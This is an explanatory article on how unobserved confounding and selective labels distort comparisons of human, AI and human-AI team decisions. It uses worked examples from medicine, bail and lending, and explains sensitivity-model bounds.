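# Unobserved confounding in comparisons of human, AI and joint human-AI decisions

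## What is compared when a human and an AI decide together

Unobserved confounding is a bias that arises when something missing from the data influenced both a decision and its result. It has long been a problem in medicine and economics, and it now makes it harder to tell whether a person, an AI model, or the two together make better decisions. Hospitals, courts and banks hold large files of past decisions and outcomes that could be used to compare them, but the people who made those decisions often acted on information they never wrote down.

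A doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The health record lists the patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results. The doctor notices that the patient is much frailer than the record suggests, so she withholds the drug, but she doesn't write down why. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) starts from a similar case, in which the unrecorded factors are the patient's lifestyle and mental well-being. An analyst later finds two patients with identical records, one treated and one not, and the treated patient did better. That gap may be due partly to the drug and partly to the untreated patient's frailty. A model trained on these records will overstate the drug's benefit, and so will an estimate of how patients would fare if the model made the choice.

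### The three systems and complementarity

The comparison involves three systems: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI. Researchers score each by its loss, the average cost of its errors, so lower is better. Complementarity means that the human and the AI together achieve better results than the human alone and than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on losses:

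L(human with AI) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates the condition with an example. Doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 with an average error of 0.75 grades, while an algorithm's average error is 0.5. The patients fall into two equally common groups. In the first, the doctors' error is 1 and the algorithm's is 0.35; in the second, the doctors' error is 0.5 and the algorithm's is 0.65. Suppose the doctors rely heavily on their own judgement in the first group and heavily on the algorithm in the second, so that each group's grades depend mostly on the less accurate source. The combined average error is then 0.79, higher than that of the doctors or the algorithm alone. A perfect combiner would use the algorithm's grades in the first group and the doctors' in the second, for an average error of 0.425,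 lower than either alone.

So complementarity requires that the human and the AI make errors on different cases, and that someone can recognise which cases those are. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, a decision maker can build strategies that guarantee an improvement. They also observe that people routinely fail to achieve these gains even when the model's output is useful.

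A team that outperforms the doctors but not the algorithm fails the condition, although Donahue and colleagues point out that such a team would still improve on a hospital where doctors now work unaided. A human and an AI that both perform poorly can meet the condition if they do slightly better together than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues add that nobody can check the condition at the moment of decision, because computing a loss requires the true outcomes.

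### Deferral and advice

"Human with AI" covers two arrangements. Under deferral, a routing rule sends each case to either the AI or the human to decide. Under advice, the human decides every case after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Deferral is easier to study from old files than advice is. Under deferral, the final decision is always one that the unaided human or the model would have made, so the analyst needs the results of each party's decisions but no theory of how people react to a recommendation. (This assumes that humans decide as before when the rule sends them only some of the cases, perhaps the harder ones.) Under advice, the analyst also has to account for how the human responds. A judge may ignore the recommendation, always follow it, or follow it only when it confirms a hunch. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore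 gives each case two potential decisions: D(1), which the human makes with the recommendation, and D(0), which the human makes without it. No one can observe both for the same case, and files from before the AI was introduced contain no D(1).

Routing and advice also use the expert's knowledge differently. If a patient's frailty is not in the data, a routing rule cannot use it to decide who goes to the doctor, and the doctor can notice it only in the patients who happen to be sent. When the AI gives advice instead, the doctor sees every patient and can consider frailty in each case.

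### Potential outcomes, propensity scores and weighting

The potential outcome Y(d) is the outcome a case would have if decision d were taken, whether or not it was. The patient in the opening example has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The file contains only the one that followed the doctor's choice.

Recorded features, written X, are the data the model can use, such as age and laboratory results. A hidden confounder, written U, is a factor, such as a patient's frailty, that influenced both the expert's decision and the outcome but is missing from the data.

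The propensity score is the probability that a case receives a given decision. Gao and Yin distinguish the nominal propensity, which depends only on X, from the true propensity, which also depends on the hidden confounder. An analyst can estimate the nominal propensity from the file, but generally can't estimate the true propensity from the file alone. Suppose 200 patients have the same record, but 100 are robust and 100 are frail. Doctors give the drug to 60 of the robust patients and 20 of the frail ones. The nominal propensity is 80 in 200, or 0.4, for every patient, while the true propensity is 0.6 for robust patients and 0.2 for frail ones.

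Inverse-propensity weighting estimates a new policy's results by weighting each past case by one over the probability of the decision it received. To estimate what would happen if all 200 patients got the drug, the analyst reweights the 80 who did. With the true propensities, each treated robust patient counts 1/0.6 times and each treated frail patient counts five times, which restores the original 100 robust and 100 frail patients. With the nominal propensity, every treated patient counts 2.5 times, so the weighted group contains 150 robust patients and 50 frail ones. The estimate then describes a healthier population than the one the policy would treat. Such errors can be large enough to reverse the ranking of human and AI. One way to bound them is the marginal sensitivity model, which caps the distance between nominal and true propensities.

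### Selective labels

Every patient in the drug example has a recorded outcome, but in other settings one of the two decisions often yields none. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Bail records therefore contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, and a model's accuracy within that group may differ from its accuracy among all defendants.

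Whether an outcome is observed can depend on more than one person's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge decides whether to set bail and at what amount, and the defendant then either pays or does not. Lending has the same structure, since a repayment history exists only if the bank offered a loan and the applicant took it. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, stress that applicants, like judges, may act on private information when deciding whether to take a loan.

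In medical testing, too, a result exists only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital to study whether doctors tested the right patients for heart attack. Their risk model flagged many patients whom doctors had sent home untested. This disagreement alone doesn't prove that the doctors were wrong, because they could also see how patients looked and hear what they said.

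### When missing outcomes do harm

With selective labels, the decision determines which outcomes are missing. Hidden confounding occurs when some of people's reasons for a decision also predict the outcome but are not in the data. Either problem can occur without the other, but missing outcomes are harmless only when there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge draws lots to release 60 of them and detain the other 40. Twelve of the 60 fail to return to court. No one can observe whether the 40 would have returned, but because the judge chose them by lot, the analyst can expect about eight of them to have failed, for an overall rate of 20 percent if all 100 had been released. Now suppose the judge instead detained those 40 because of their answers in the courtroom. The failure rate among the released may not apply to them, so the overall rate could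 be anywhere from 12 percent, if all 40 would have returned, to 52 percent, if none would have.

Missing outcomes are harmless when, among people with the same recorded features, those with a missing outcome face the same risk as those whose outcome is known. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that under this assumption an algorithm's accuracy and fairness can be determined exactly from the data, and they estimate both by inverse-propensity weighting. They also need overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that condition. Some offenders may be ineligible for bail, in which case no released defendant resembles them and weighting cannot fill the gap.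 The correction can therefore fail when experts always agree on a type of case, even if everything they used is recorded.

The assumption of equal risk is also hard to believe when experts see more than the data contain. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) instead assume that tested and untested patients differ in risk even when their recorded features match, because doctors notice how much pain a patient is in.

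Researchers can rarely measure the effect of a variable that doctors could use and the model could not, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer could do so directly for the electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). Their main model did not use ECGs, which many medical datasets lack and which they had for only some patients. When they added the ECGs for those patients, predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of them, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The model without ECGs had overestimated these patients' risk. Doctors had chosen who got an ECG, so the figure may not apply to all patients.

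### The double role of private information

Private information is what the expert knows about a case and the model does not. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes this information as a potential source of complementarity and, because the model lacks it, of unreliable predictions. Complementarity can also arise without private information, as the two groups of patients in the severity example show. But private information is the expert's hardest advantage to remove by improving the model, because the model can't learn it from a file that omits it.

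A doctor's impression of a patient's frailty can improve decisions only if frailty bears on the outcome and the doctor acts on that impression. Under the same two conditions, the impression is a hidden confounder. A judge's general leniency, by contrast, affects who goes free but is unrelated to how a particular defendant would behave, so it causes no confounding and provides no useful information about the case.

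Finding a hidden confounder in the data does not settle whether the human adds anything, because an expert can act on a relevant but unrecorded sign and still misjudge it. A doctor might, for instance, withhold a drug from the frail patients who would gain most from it. The sign then confounds the data and makes the decisions worse. Mullainathan and Obermeyer find that emergency doctors give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain, and there is no obvious reason why they should weigh unrecorded impressions better.

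### What past records contain for each system

Suppose the records come from humans who worked without AI and, as in the drug example, each case has an outcome under the decision taken.

| System | Its decisions on past cases | The outcomes of those decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | On file | On file |
| AI alone | Obtained by running the model on old cases | On file where the model agrees with the human; counterfactual elsewhere |
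| Deferral | Obtained by running the routing rule and the model | On file for cases that go to the human, and where the model agrees with the human; counterfactual elsewhere |
| Advice | Unknown, since no human saw a recommendation | Counterfactual wherever advice would have changed the decision |

Only the system that produced the records can be read straight off them. Gao and Yin's formula for a deferral system puts the division into symbols. Let Y be a loss, φ(X) the probability that the rule sends a case to the human, C(X) the cost of the human's time, and π(D|X) the probability that the model would choose the decision D that the human in fact took. Leaving out a normalising term that equals one on average, the expected loss is the average over past cases of

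φ(X) · [Y + C(X)] + (1 − φ(X)) · π(D|X) · Y / P(D | X, U)

The term before the plus sign uses the recorded outcomes unadjusted. The term after it is an inverse-propensity estimate that divides by the true propensity, which the analyst does not know. Hidden confounding enters the calculation only through the second term, on the AI's side.

Selective labels further reduce the recorded data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, repayment data showed which decision was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment data, although these were the cases that mattered for expanding access to credit.

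Even the human's own error rate then cannot be calculated. A court can count the released defendants who went on to offend, but not the detained defendants who would have behaved well. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that if AI recommendations are randomly assigned to cases, the difference between the judge's error rates with and without them can be estimated from the data, even though neither rate is known.

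Where an AI tool has been in use for years, the recorded results come from people who decided with its help, and there are no results for unaided humans. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) considers records of this kind.

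## How a hidden confounder can reverse the comparison

A doctor who makes good use of unrecorded information can outperform an AI and still appear to do worse. Gao and Yin show how with an example small enough to work by hand. They measure risk, so lower numbers are better, and reversing the signs turns the numbers into gains.

### A doctor and an AI with identical records

In this example, all the patients have the same record. Half are responders (U = 1), who gain 2 if treated with a drug and 0 if not. The other half are non-responders (U = 0), who gain 0 if treated and 1 if not. The doctor notices an unrecorded sign that partly separates the two groups, and she makes the right choice for any patient with probability 0.5 + g. At g = 0 she is guessing, and at g = 0.5 she is always right. The AI sees only the record, so it can't tell the patients apart. Its best policy is to treat everyone,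 which yields an average gain of 1, compared with 0.5 for treating no one.

The doctor gets 2 from each responder she judges correctly and 1 from each such non-responder, so her average is

0.5 · (0.5 + g) · 2 + 0.5 · (0.5 + g) · 1 = 0.75 + 1.5g

She overtakes the AI once g exceeds 1/6, which means being right about two times in three.

Suppose an analyst has to estimate the AI's average from records of the doctor's past decisions. The doctor treats half of all patients whatever the value of g, so the nominal propensity is 0.5 for everyone. Weighting by this propensity gives every treated patient the same weight, which makes the estimate for treating everyone equal to the average gain of the patients the doctor treated. Responders make up a share 0.5 + g of those patients, so this naive estimate is 1 + 2g.

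| g | Doctor | AI, true value | AI, naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At g = 0.3, for example, the doctor treats 80 of 100 responders and 20 of 100 non-responders. The treated patients gain 160 in total, or 1.6 each. The 100 untreated patients gain 80, or 0.8 each, so her overall average is 1.2. She is 0.2 better than the AI, but the naive estimate makes her look 0.4 worse. With the true propensities, which the analyst doesn't know, the weights would be 1/0.8 for treated responders and 1/0.2 for treated non-responders, and the AI's estimated average would fall to 1.0.

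The AI's apparent lead is 0.25 + 0.5g, so the naive estimate always puts it ahead, and the better the doctor, the better the AI looks. At g = 0.5 the estimate is 2.0, although even a perfect decision maker could average only 1.5. (For treating no one, the naive gain is 0.5 + g. Gao and Yin print the matching risk as −0.5 + γ, where γ is their symbol for g, but it should be −0.5 − γ. The slip does not affect their conclusion.)

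This result holds for any numbers. The doctor's 1.2 is the average of the treated patients' 1.6 and the untreated patients' 0.8. In any group with the same record, the human's average must lie between the averages for the two actions, so it can't exceed the higher one. If an AI always picks the action with the higher recorded average, a naive comparison will never show the human ahead, however much the human knows. The human can appear ahead only if the AI fails to pick that action, perhaps because the model is too simple. Gao and Yin note that in earlier work on deferral, complementarity came mainly from such misspecified models, whereas in their work it comes mainly from the hidden confounder.

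The naive estimates rank the AI's two options correctly, giving 1.6 for treating everyone and 0.8 for treating no one, where the true values are 1.0 and 0.5. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) makes the related point that in bail and lending, it is often possible to rank people accurately by risk even when the level of risk can't be estimated well. A hospital could therefore use its records to choose the better of two models and still be wrong about whether that model should replace the doctor.

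### Hidden complementarity

With only one kind of record, the best team sends everyone to whichever party is better. A team can beat both parties only if the doctor's advantage varies with information available to the routing rule. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical reason to expect such variation. For a young man with a single thyroid nodule and normal thyroid function, a family history of thyroid cancer is critical to deciding whether to biopsy immediately. For a post-menopausal woman with the same nodule and past radiation exposure, family history matters less because she needs a biopsy anyway. If family history is missing from the data, it confounds the young man's treatment much more than the woman's.

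This constructed illustration extends Gao and Yin's example. Suppose the hospital treats equal numbers of younger and older patients and records their ages. The gains are as before in both groups. The doctor reads the hidden sign well in younger patients (g = 0.3) but not at all in older ones (g = 0). She averages 1.2 for younger patients and 0.75 for older ones, or 0.975 overall, while an AI that treats everyone averages 1.0 in both groups. A team that sends younger patients to the doctor and older ones to the AI averages 1.1, which is higher than either alone, so it achieves complementarity.

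The analyst's naive estimate for the AI is 1.6 among younger patients, which is too high, and 1.0 among older patients, which is correct. This gives 1.3 overall. The estimate for the team is 1.1, which is correct because the doctor's results are on file and there is no confounding among the older patients. The team therefore appears to do 0.2 worse than the AI, although it actually does 0.1 better.

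Gao and Yin prove that a routing rule should assign a case to the human when the human's expected risk, including the cost of their time, is below the AI's. Under the true values, the younger patients should go to the doctor as long as her time costs less than 0.2 per patient, but under the naive estimates the AI should decide every case. If the hospital followed the naive estimates, it would see the mistake only after the change, when the younger patients' average fell from 1.2 to 1.0.

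### Spurious complementarity

A second constructed case shows the opposite error. Here the hidden confounder is severity. Among patients with the same record, half are severely ill and half mildly ill, and the doctor can tell which. Without treatment, severe patients have a health score of 0 and mild ones a score of 3. Treatment adds 1 to every patient's score, but the doctor thinks mild patients can usually do without it, so she treats 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the mild ones.

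The doctor's average score is 2.0, while an AI that treats everyone would achieve 2.5. But four in five of the patients she treated were severe, so their average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Using that average as the AI's score makes the AI look 0.4 worse than the doctor, when it is actually 0.5 better. An analyst who relied on the file would leave these patients to the doctor, and they would do worse than under the AI.

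This can produce apparent complementarity. Suppose these patients are the younger half of a larger group. The older half has the same mix of severity, but the doctor decides their treatment by tossing a coin. Among the older patients, she again averages 2.0 and the AI 2.5, but the naive estimate for the AI is now correct. A team that defers the younger patients to the doctor and leaves the older ones to the AI averages 2.25. Across both halves, the naive estimate for the AI alone is 2.05, so the team appears to beat both the doctor and the AI, although it is 0.25 worse than the AI.

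| Constructed case | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden complementarity, true values | 0.975 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Hidden complementarity, naive estimates | 0.975 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Spurious complementarity, true values | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Spurious complementarity, naive estimates | 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.25 |

In the severity case, the AI's policy of treating everyone can't have come from the doctor's records and would have to come from somewhere else, such as a guideline based on a randomized trial. The younger patients she left untreated average 2.4, against 1.6 for those she treated, so a model trained on these records would learn not to treat younger patients. That policy would really yield 1.5, worse than the doctor's 2.0. So an AI trained on the doctor's records is likely to look too good, while one whose policy comes from elsewhere can look too good or too bad.

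### The direction of the error

For a hidden factor that half the patients have, Demirel and colleagues derive a formula for the bias. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average outcomes under treatment for patients with and without the factor, and let e₁ and e₀ be their probabilities of receiving it. The naive estimate for treating everyone then differs from the true value by

(m₁ − m₀) · (e₁ − e₀) / 2(e₁ + e₀)

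In Gao and Yin's example at g = 0.3, this is 2 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.6, the gap between 1.6 and 1.0. For the younger patients in the severity case it is −3 × 0.6 / 2 = −0.9, the gap between 1.6 and 2.5. (Demirel and colleagues define bias as the true value minus the naive one, but the formula they print gives the naive value minus the true one.)

The sign of the bias depends on whether the patients the expert tends to treat do better or worse under treatment than the others would, not on whether they benefit more from it. In the severity case, everyone benefits equally, but the treated patients still have worse outcomes because they were sicker to begin with.

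Epidemiologists call this pattern confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, defines it as occurring when the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome. Studies of intensive care are especially prone to it. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* explains that intensive care doctors often choose treatments according to how ill a patient is. A study can then find a link between treatment and outcome that is due only to severity.

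Poor health can also make a treatment look better than it is, as when doctors withhold a drug from frail patients. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues describe a case that could work this way. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and so delay antibiotics. If the patients with heart failure also die more often, prompt antibiotics will seem to save more lives than they do. Demirel and colleagues give a similar example from COVID-19 vaccination. People of higher socioeconomic status may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to take other precautions, which would inflate estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness.

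The direction of the bias also depends on how well the expert uses the information. Suppose the doctor in Gao and Yin's example misreads the sign, so that g = −0.3 and she is right only one time in five. She averages 0.3, and the naive estimate for treating everyone is 0.4, below the true value of 1.0. The AI still scores higher than she does, but its lead appears to be 0.1 instead of 0.7.

In a simulator, researchers can measure the error directly by running the new policy and comparing its reward with the value estimated from records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such an experiment on simulated sepsis care. Researchers estimated a learned policy's value from records, including with a method that used a causal model to simulate what would have happened to each patient under the policy. These estimates were much higher than the policy's actual reward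 in the simulator.

### Why more data does not help

In one hypothetical hospital, the doctor reads the hidden sign as in Gao and Yin's example, with g = 0.3. In a second, the doctor tosses a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, and the patients are not divided into responders and non-responders. Every patient in the second hospital has an 80 percent chance of gaining 2 if treated and an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 if not.

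The two hospitals' files look the same. In each, the doctor treated half the patients. Of the treated patients, 80 percent gained 2 and the rest gained nothing. Of the untreated patients, 80 percent gained 1 and the rest gained nothing. Both doctors therefore average 1.2 per patient. But treating everyone would yield an average of 1.0 in the first hospital and 1.6 in the second, so the AI, which treats everyone, should replace only the second doctor. The files would match however many patients they covered, so no one can tell the hospitals apart from the files alone.

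Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not correct the answer. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) trace it to the difference between observing an action and imposing it. The mix of the hidden factor among treated patients differs from the mix in the whole population. In the first hospital, 80 percent of treated patients are responders, but treating everyone would mean treating a population in which only 50 percent are. Liao and colleagues conclude that the effect of imposing an action generally can't be identified from the recorded variables without further assumptions or additional kinds of information.

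A larger sample can make matters worse by making a wrong estimate more precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for treating everyone is about 1.44 to 1.76 with 200 patients from the first hospital, and about 1.598 to 1.602 with two million. Neither interval contains the true value of 1.0, but the narrower one looks much more convincing.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) sets out an identity, published by Meng in 2018, that explains why the error doesn't shrink:

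error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here f is the share of the population whose outcome the analyst observes, σ is the spread of outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcome and whether it is observed. In the first hospital, the outcome is each patient's gain if treated, which the analyst observes only for the half whom the doctor treated. Then ρ is 0.6, and the square root and σ both equal 1, so the error is 0.6. Adding patients from the same doctor changes none of these three quantities. In the severity case, ρ is negative for the younger patients, so the error is also negative.

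Large samples also make statistical significance less informative when there is unmeasured confounding. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) compares how often a study finds a significant effect when one exists with how often it finds one when none exists. If the confounding persists as the sample grows, the ratio of these two rates can fall to 1, and a significant result is then no evidence of whether an effect exists. In a large enough dataset, a significant difference between the doctor and the AI could therefore be due entirely to confounding.

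Recording more about each patient can help even when adding more patients does not. If the hospital recorded the sign the doctor uses, the analyst could compare patients who match on that sign. Recording things that only correlate with the sign is less reliable. Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, considers data that omit the true cause but include correlated proxies. As the sample grows, a search for stable patterns finds stronger statistical support for the proxies but is not guaranteed to find the cause.

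The problem grows when treatment involves a series of decisions. To evaluate a new policy, the analyst multiplies the weights for each step, so errors in the propensities multiply too. If the nominal propensity is 0.5 and the true one is 0.8 at each of five steps, the combined weight is too large by a factor of 1.6⁵, or more than ten. Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden confounders affect every decision, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They argue that in some settings only one decision is seriously confounded. In their sepsis example, this is the first decision, whether to give antibiotics on arrival, because they assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Even for a single decision, a policy's value can't be identified if hidden confounding may be arbitrarily strong, but assuming a limit on its strength lets the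 analyst bound that value.

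## Bounding the comparison from past decisions

When an analyst cannot calculate exactly what an AI's policy would have gained, the data and assumptions can still give the least and the most it could have gained. Economists and statisticians call this partial identification. If the AI's lowest possible gain is above the gain the doctor achieved, the range is enough to show that the AI is better, whatever the doctor knew.

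### Bounds that assume nothing

In Gao and Yin's example at g = 0.3, the doctor treated half the patients, who gained 1.6 on average. The file doesn't show what the other half would have gained from the drug, but every patient's gain in the example must be between 0 and 2. The average gain from treating everyone would therefore be at least 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8 and at most 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8. The true value is 1.0, and the doctor's own average is 1.2. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990. They rest only on the logical limits of the outcome, as does the earlier range of 12 to 52 percent for the judge who detained defendants because of their answers.

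When every past case has a recorded outcome, as here, such bounds can never rule out a tie. The comparison depends only on the patients whom the AI and the doctor would treat differently. The AI's average outcome for those patients could be anything from the worst possible to the best, and that range always includes the doctor's average. A definite answer requires an assumption about how strongly hidden information influenced the doctor's decisions.

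### The marginal sensitivity model

A widely used assumption of this kind is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It limits how far hidden factors can shift the odds of a decision. If e(X) is the nominal propensity and e(X,U) the true one, the model requires that

1/Γ ≤ [e(X,U) / (1 − e(X,U))] ÷ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] ≤ Γ

The sensitivity parameter Γ is at least 1, and 1 means no hidden confounding. If half the patients with a given record receive a drug, the nominal odds of receiving it are 1. Γ = 2 then allows a patient's true odds to be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, a probability between one third and two thirds. The analyst doesn't need to say what the hidden factors are. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) uses the potential outcome itself in place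 of U.

The limit on the odds becomes a limit on the weights. The nominal weight is w = 1/e(X), so the nominal odds of treatment equal 1/(w − 1). The true weight W = 1/e(X,U) is related to the true odds in the same way. If the odds can differ by at most a factor of Γ, so can W − 1 and w − 1, and therefore

1 + (w − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(w − 1)

A treated patient with weight w represents herself and w − 1 untreated patients. Her own outcome is recorded, so the 1 that counts her is fixed. Hidden confounding affects only how many untreated patients she should represent.

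At g = 0.3, the doctor treats responders with odds of 4 and non-responders with odds of 1/4, while the nominal odds are 1. Γ = 4 is therefore just large enough. The nominal weight is 2, and the true weights can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5. Of 100 treated patients, 80 gained 2 and 20 gained nothing. The lowest estimate for treating everyone gives the 80 a weight of 1.25 and the 20 a weight of 5:

(80 × 1.25 × 2) / (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 1.0

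Swapping the weights gives the highest estimate, about 1.88. The doctor's 1.2 lies between the lowest and highest estimates, so we can no longer conclude from the records that the AI is better, and at worst it is 0.2 behind her.

The upper figure is too high, since it exceeds 1.8, the upper bound without assumptions. Its weights add up to 425, although the 100 treated patients represent only 200 people, and normalising the weights (dividing by their total) hides the discrepancy. If the weights must add up to 200, the 20 non-responders account for at least 25, leaving at most 175 for the responders, so the highest gain is 175 × 2 / 200 = 1.75. The weights for the lower figure already add up to 200, so it stays at 1.0.

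Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, call this the difference between valid and sharp bounds. Valid bounds always contain the true value if the assumption holds, but they may also contain values that the data and the assumption rule out. Sharp bounds exclude all such values. The paper's formula for sharp bounds also gives 1.0 to 1.75 here. Other values of Γ give the following ranges.

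| Γ | Gain from treating everyone | AI's lead over the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 1.73 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.0 to 1.75 | −0.2 to 0.55 |
| No limit | 0.8 to 1.8 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

An analyst who chose Γ = 2 would wrongly conclude that the AI is better. That conclusion holds until Γ reaches its breakdown value, which is 3 (or 2.67 with normalised weights). At Γ = 4, treating no one yields between 0.5 and 0.875, so the records do establish that treating everyone is the better of the AI's two options.

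The choice of Γ also nearly determines the answer. In this example, the smallest Γ that fits the doctor is (0.5 + g)/(0.5 − g). It is 1 for a doctor who guesses, 2 for one who just matches the AI and 4 at g = 0.3. For a doctor who is always right, no finite Γ is large enough. An analyst who assumes a small Γ therefore assumes that the doctor makes little use of the hidden sign and so can't gain much advantage from it.

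Values of Γ from different models are not interchangeable. An older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum compares the odds for two patients with the same record to each other, not to the nominal odds. In that model, the doctor's odds of 4 and 1/4 would require a limit of 16.

### Sharper bounds for real data

Real records differ from patient to patient, so the analyst has to estimate propensities and outcomes before computing any bounds. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou's influential 2018 method for such records searches for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over a baseline. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, show that this method uses a loose bound and therefore recommends treatment too rarely. In their simulated data, the true Γ was about 4.5, and a policy learned assuming no hidden confounding treated 95 percent of people. As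 the assumed Γ rose, the share treated fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method but only gradually under the version with a sharp bound.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the sharp bound that also covers choices among more than two treatments, and extends it to bound the improvement over an existing standard of care. Its estimator makes the best possible use of a limited sample but doesn't narrow the range that hidden confounding leaves open.

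Narrowing that range requires extra information, such as an instrument. In *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) combine an instrument with the marginal sensitivity model. In numerical experiments, this gives narrower confidence sets than the sensitivity model alone.

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) relaxes the model instead. A finite Γ implies that every patient has some chance of either decision, which is false if a doctor never gives a drug to patients she considers too frail. The paper adds a second parameter so that the model also covers data in which this condition fails.

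### Ignoring the cases on which both agree

Comparing two policies takes less information than evaluating each one. Guerdan and colleagues show this for selective labels, where an outcome is recorded only if the current decision maker said yes. Cases on which the policies agree add the same amount to each policy's accuracy, so they cancel in the difference even if their outcomes are unknown.

In the following constructed example, a yes is correct if the case is truly positive, and a no is correct if it is negative.

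| Decisions | Share of cases | Truly positive | Model's accuracy minus the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20% | On file | 0 |
| Both say no | 60% | Unknown | 0 |
| Only the human says yes | 10% | 30% | 0.04 |
| Only the model says yes | 10% | Unknown | −0.10 to 0.10 |

Where only the human said yes, the model was right in 7 percent of all cases and the human in 3 percent, so the model leads by 0.04. Where only the model said yes, it could be right every time, which would add 0.10 to its lead, or never, which would subtract 0.10. The total difference, model minus human, is therefore between −0.06 and 0.14.

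Bounding each policy separately and then subtracting would give a range of −0.66 to 0.74. The lower end is impossible because it assumes that the 60 percent of cases where both decisions are no are all positive when scoring the model and all negative when scoring the human.

Even the narrower range includes zero. But if the analyst has reason to believe that between 55 and 80 percent of the model-only cases are positive, the difference lies between 0.05 and 0.10, and the model is more accurate. The marginal sensitivity model can supply such limits. It implies that, among cases with the same record, the positive rate for those the human refused is within a factor of Γ of the rate for those the human approved. If two thirds of the approved cases were positive, Γ = 1.2 gives a positive rate of 56 to 80 percent for the refused ones. Guerdan and colleagues' formula uses only this limit on the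 positive rate, but the negative rate must also be within a factor of Γ. The negative rate for the refused cases therefore lies between 28 and 40 percent, which narrows their positive rate to between 60 and 72 percent.

Cancelling helps with accuracy, but not with positive predictive value, the share of a policy's yes decisions that are correct. When both policies say yes, the outcome is already recorded, so there is no uncertainty to remove. In one simulation, Guerdan and colleagues could demonstrate a difference in the true positive rate (the share of positive cases that receive a yes) up to Γ = 2.3, compared with 1.4 using separate bounds. They also found that the intervals could miss the true difference when confounding exceeded the assumed limit.

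The same reasoning applies to deferral, because a team and the AI alone make identical decisions on every case the team leaves to the AI. In the earlier example of hidden complementarity, the team sends younger patients to the doctor and older ones to the AI. With Γ = 4 in both age groups, separate sharp bounds on the team and the AI alone give a range from the team being 0.65 behind to it being 0.475 ahead. Outcomes for the older patients cancel in the comparison, which narrows the range to between 0.275 behind and 0.1 ahead. The true lead of 0.1 is at the top of this range, but the range also includes deficits, so the records allow for complementarity without establishing it.

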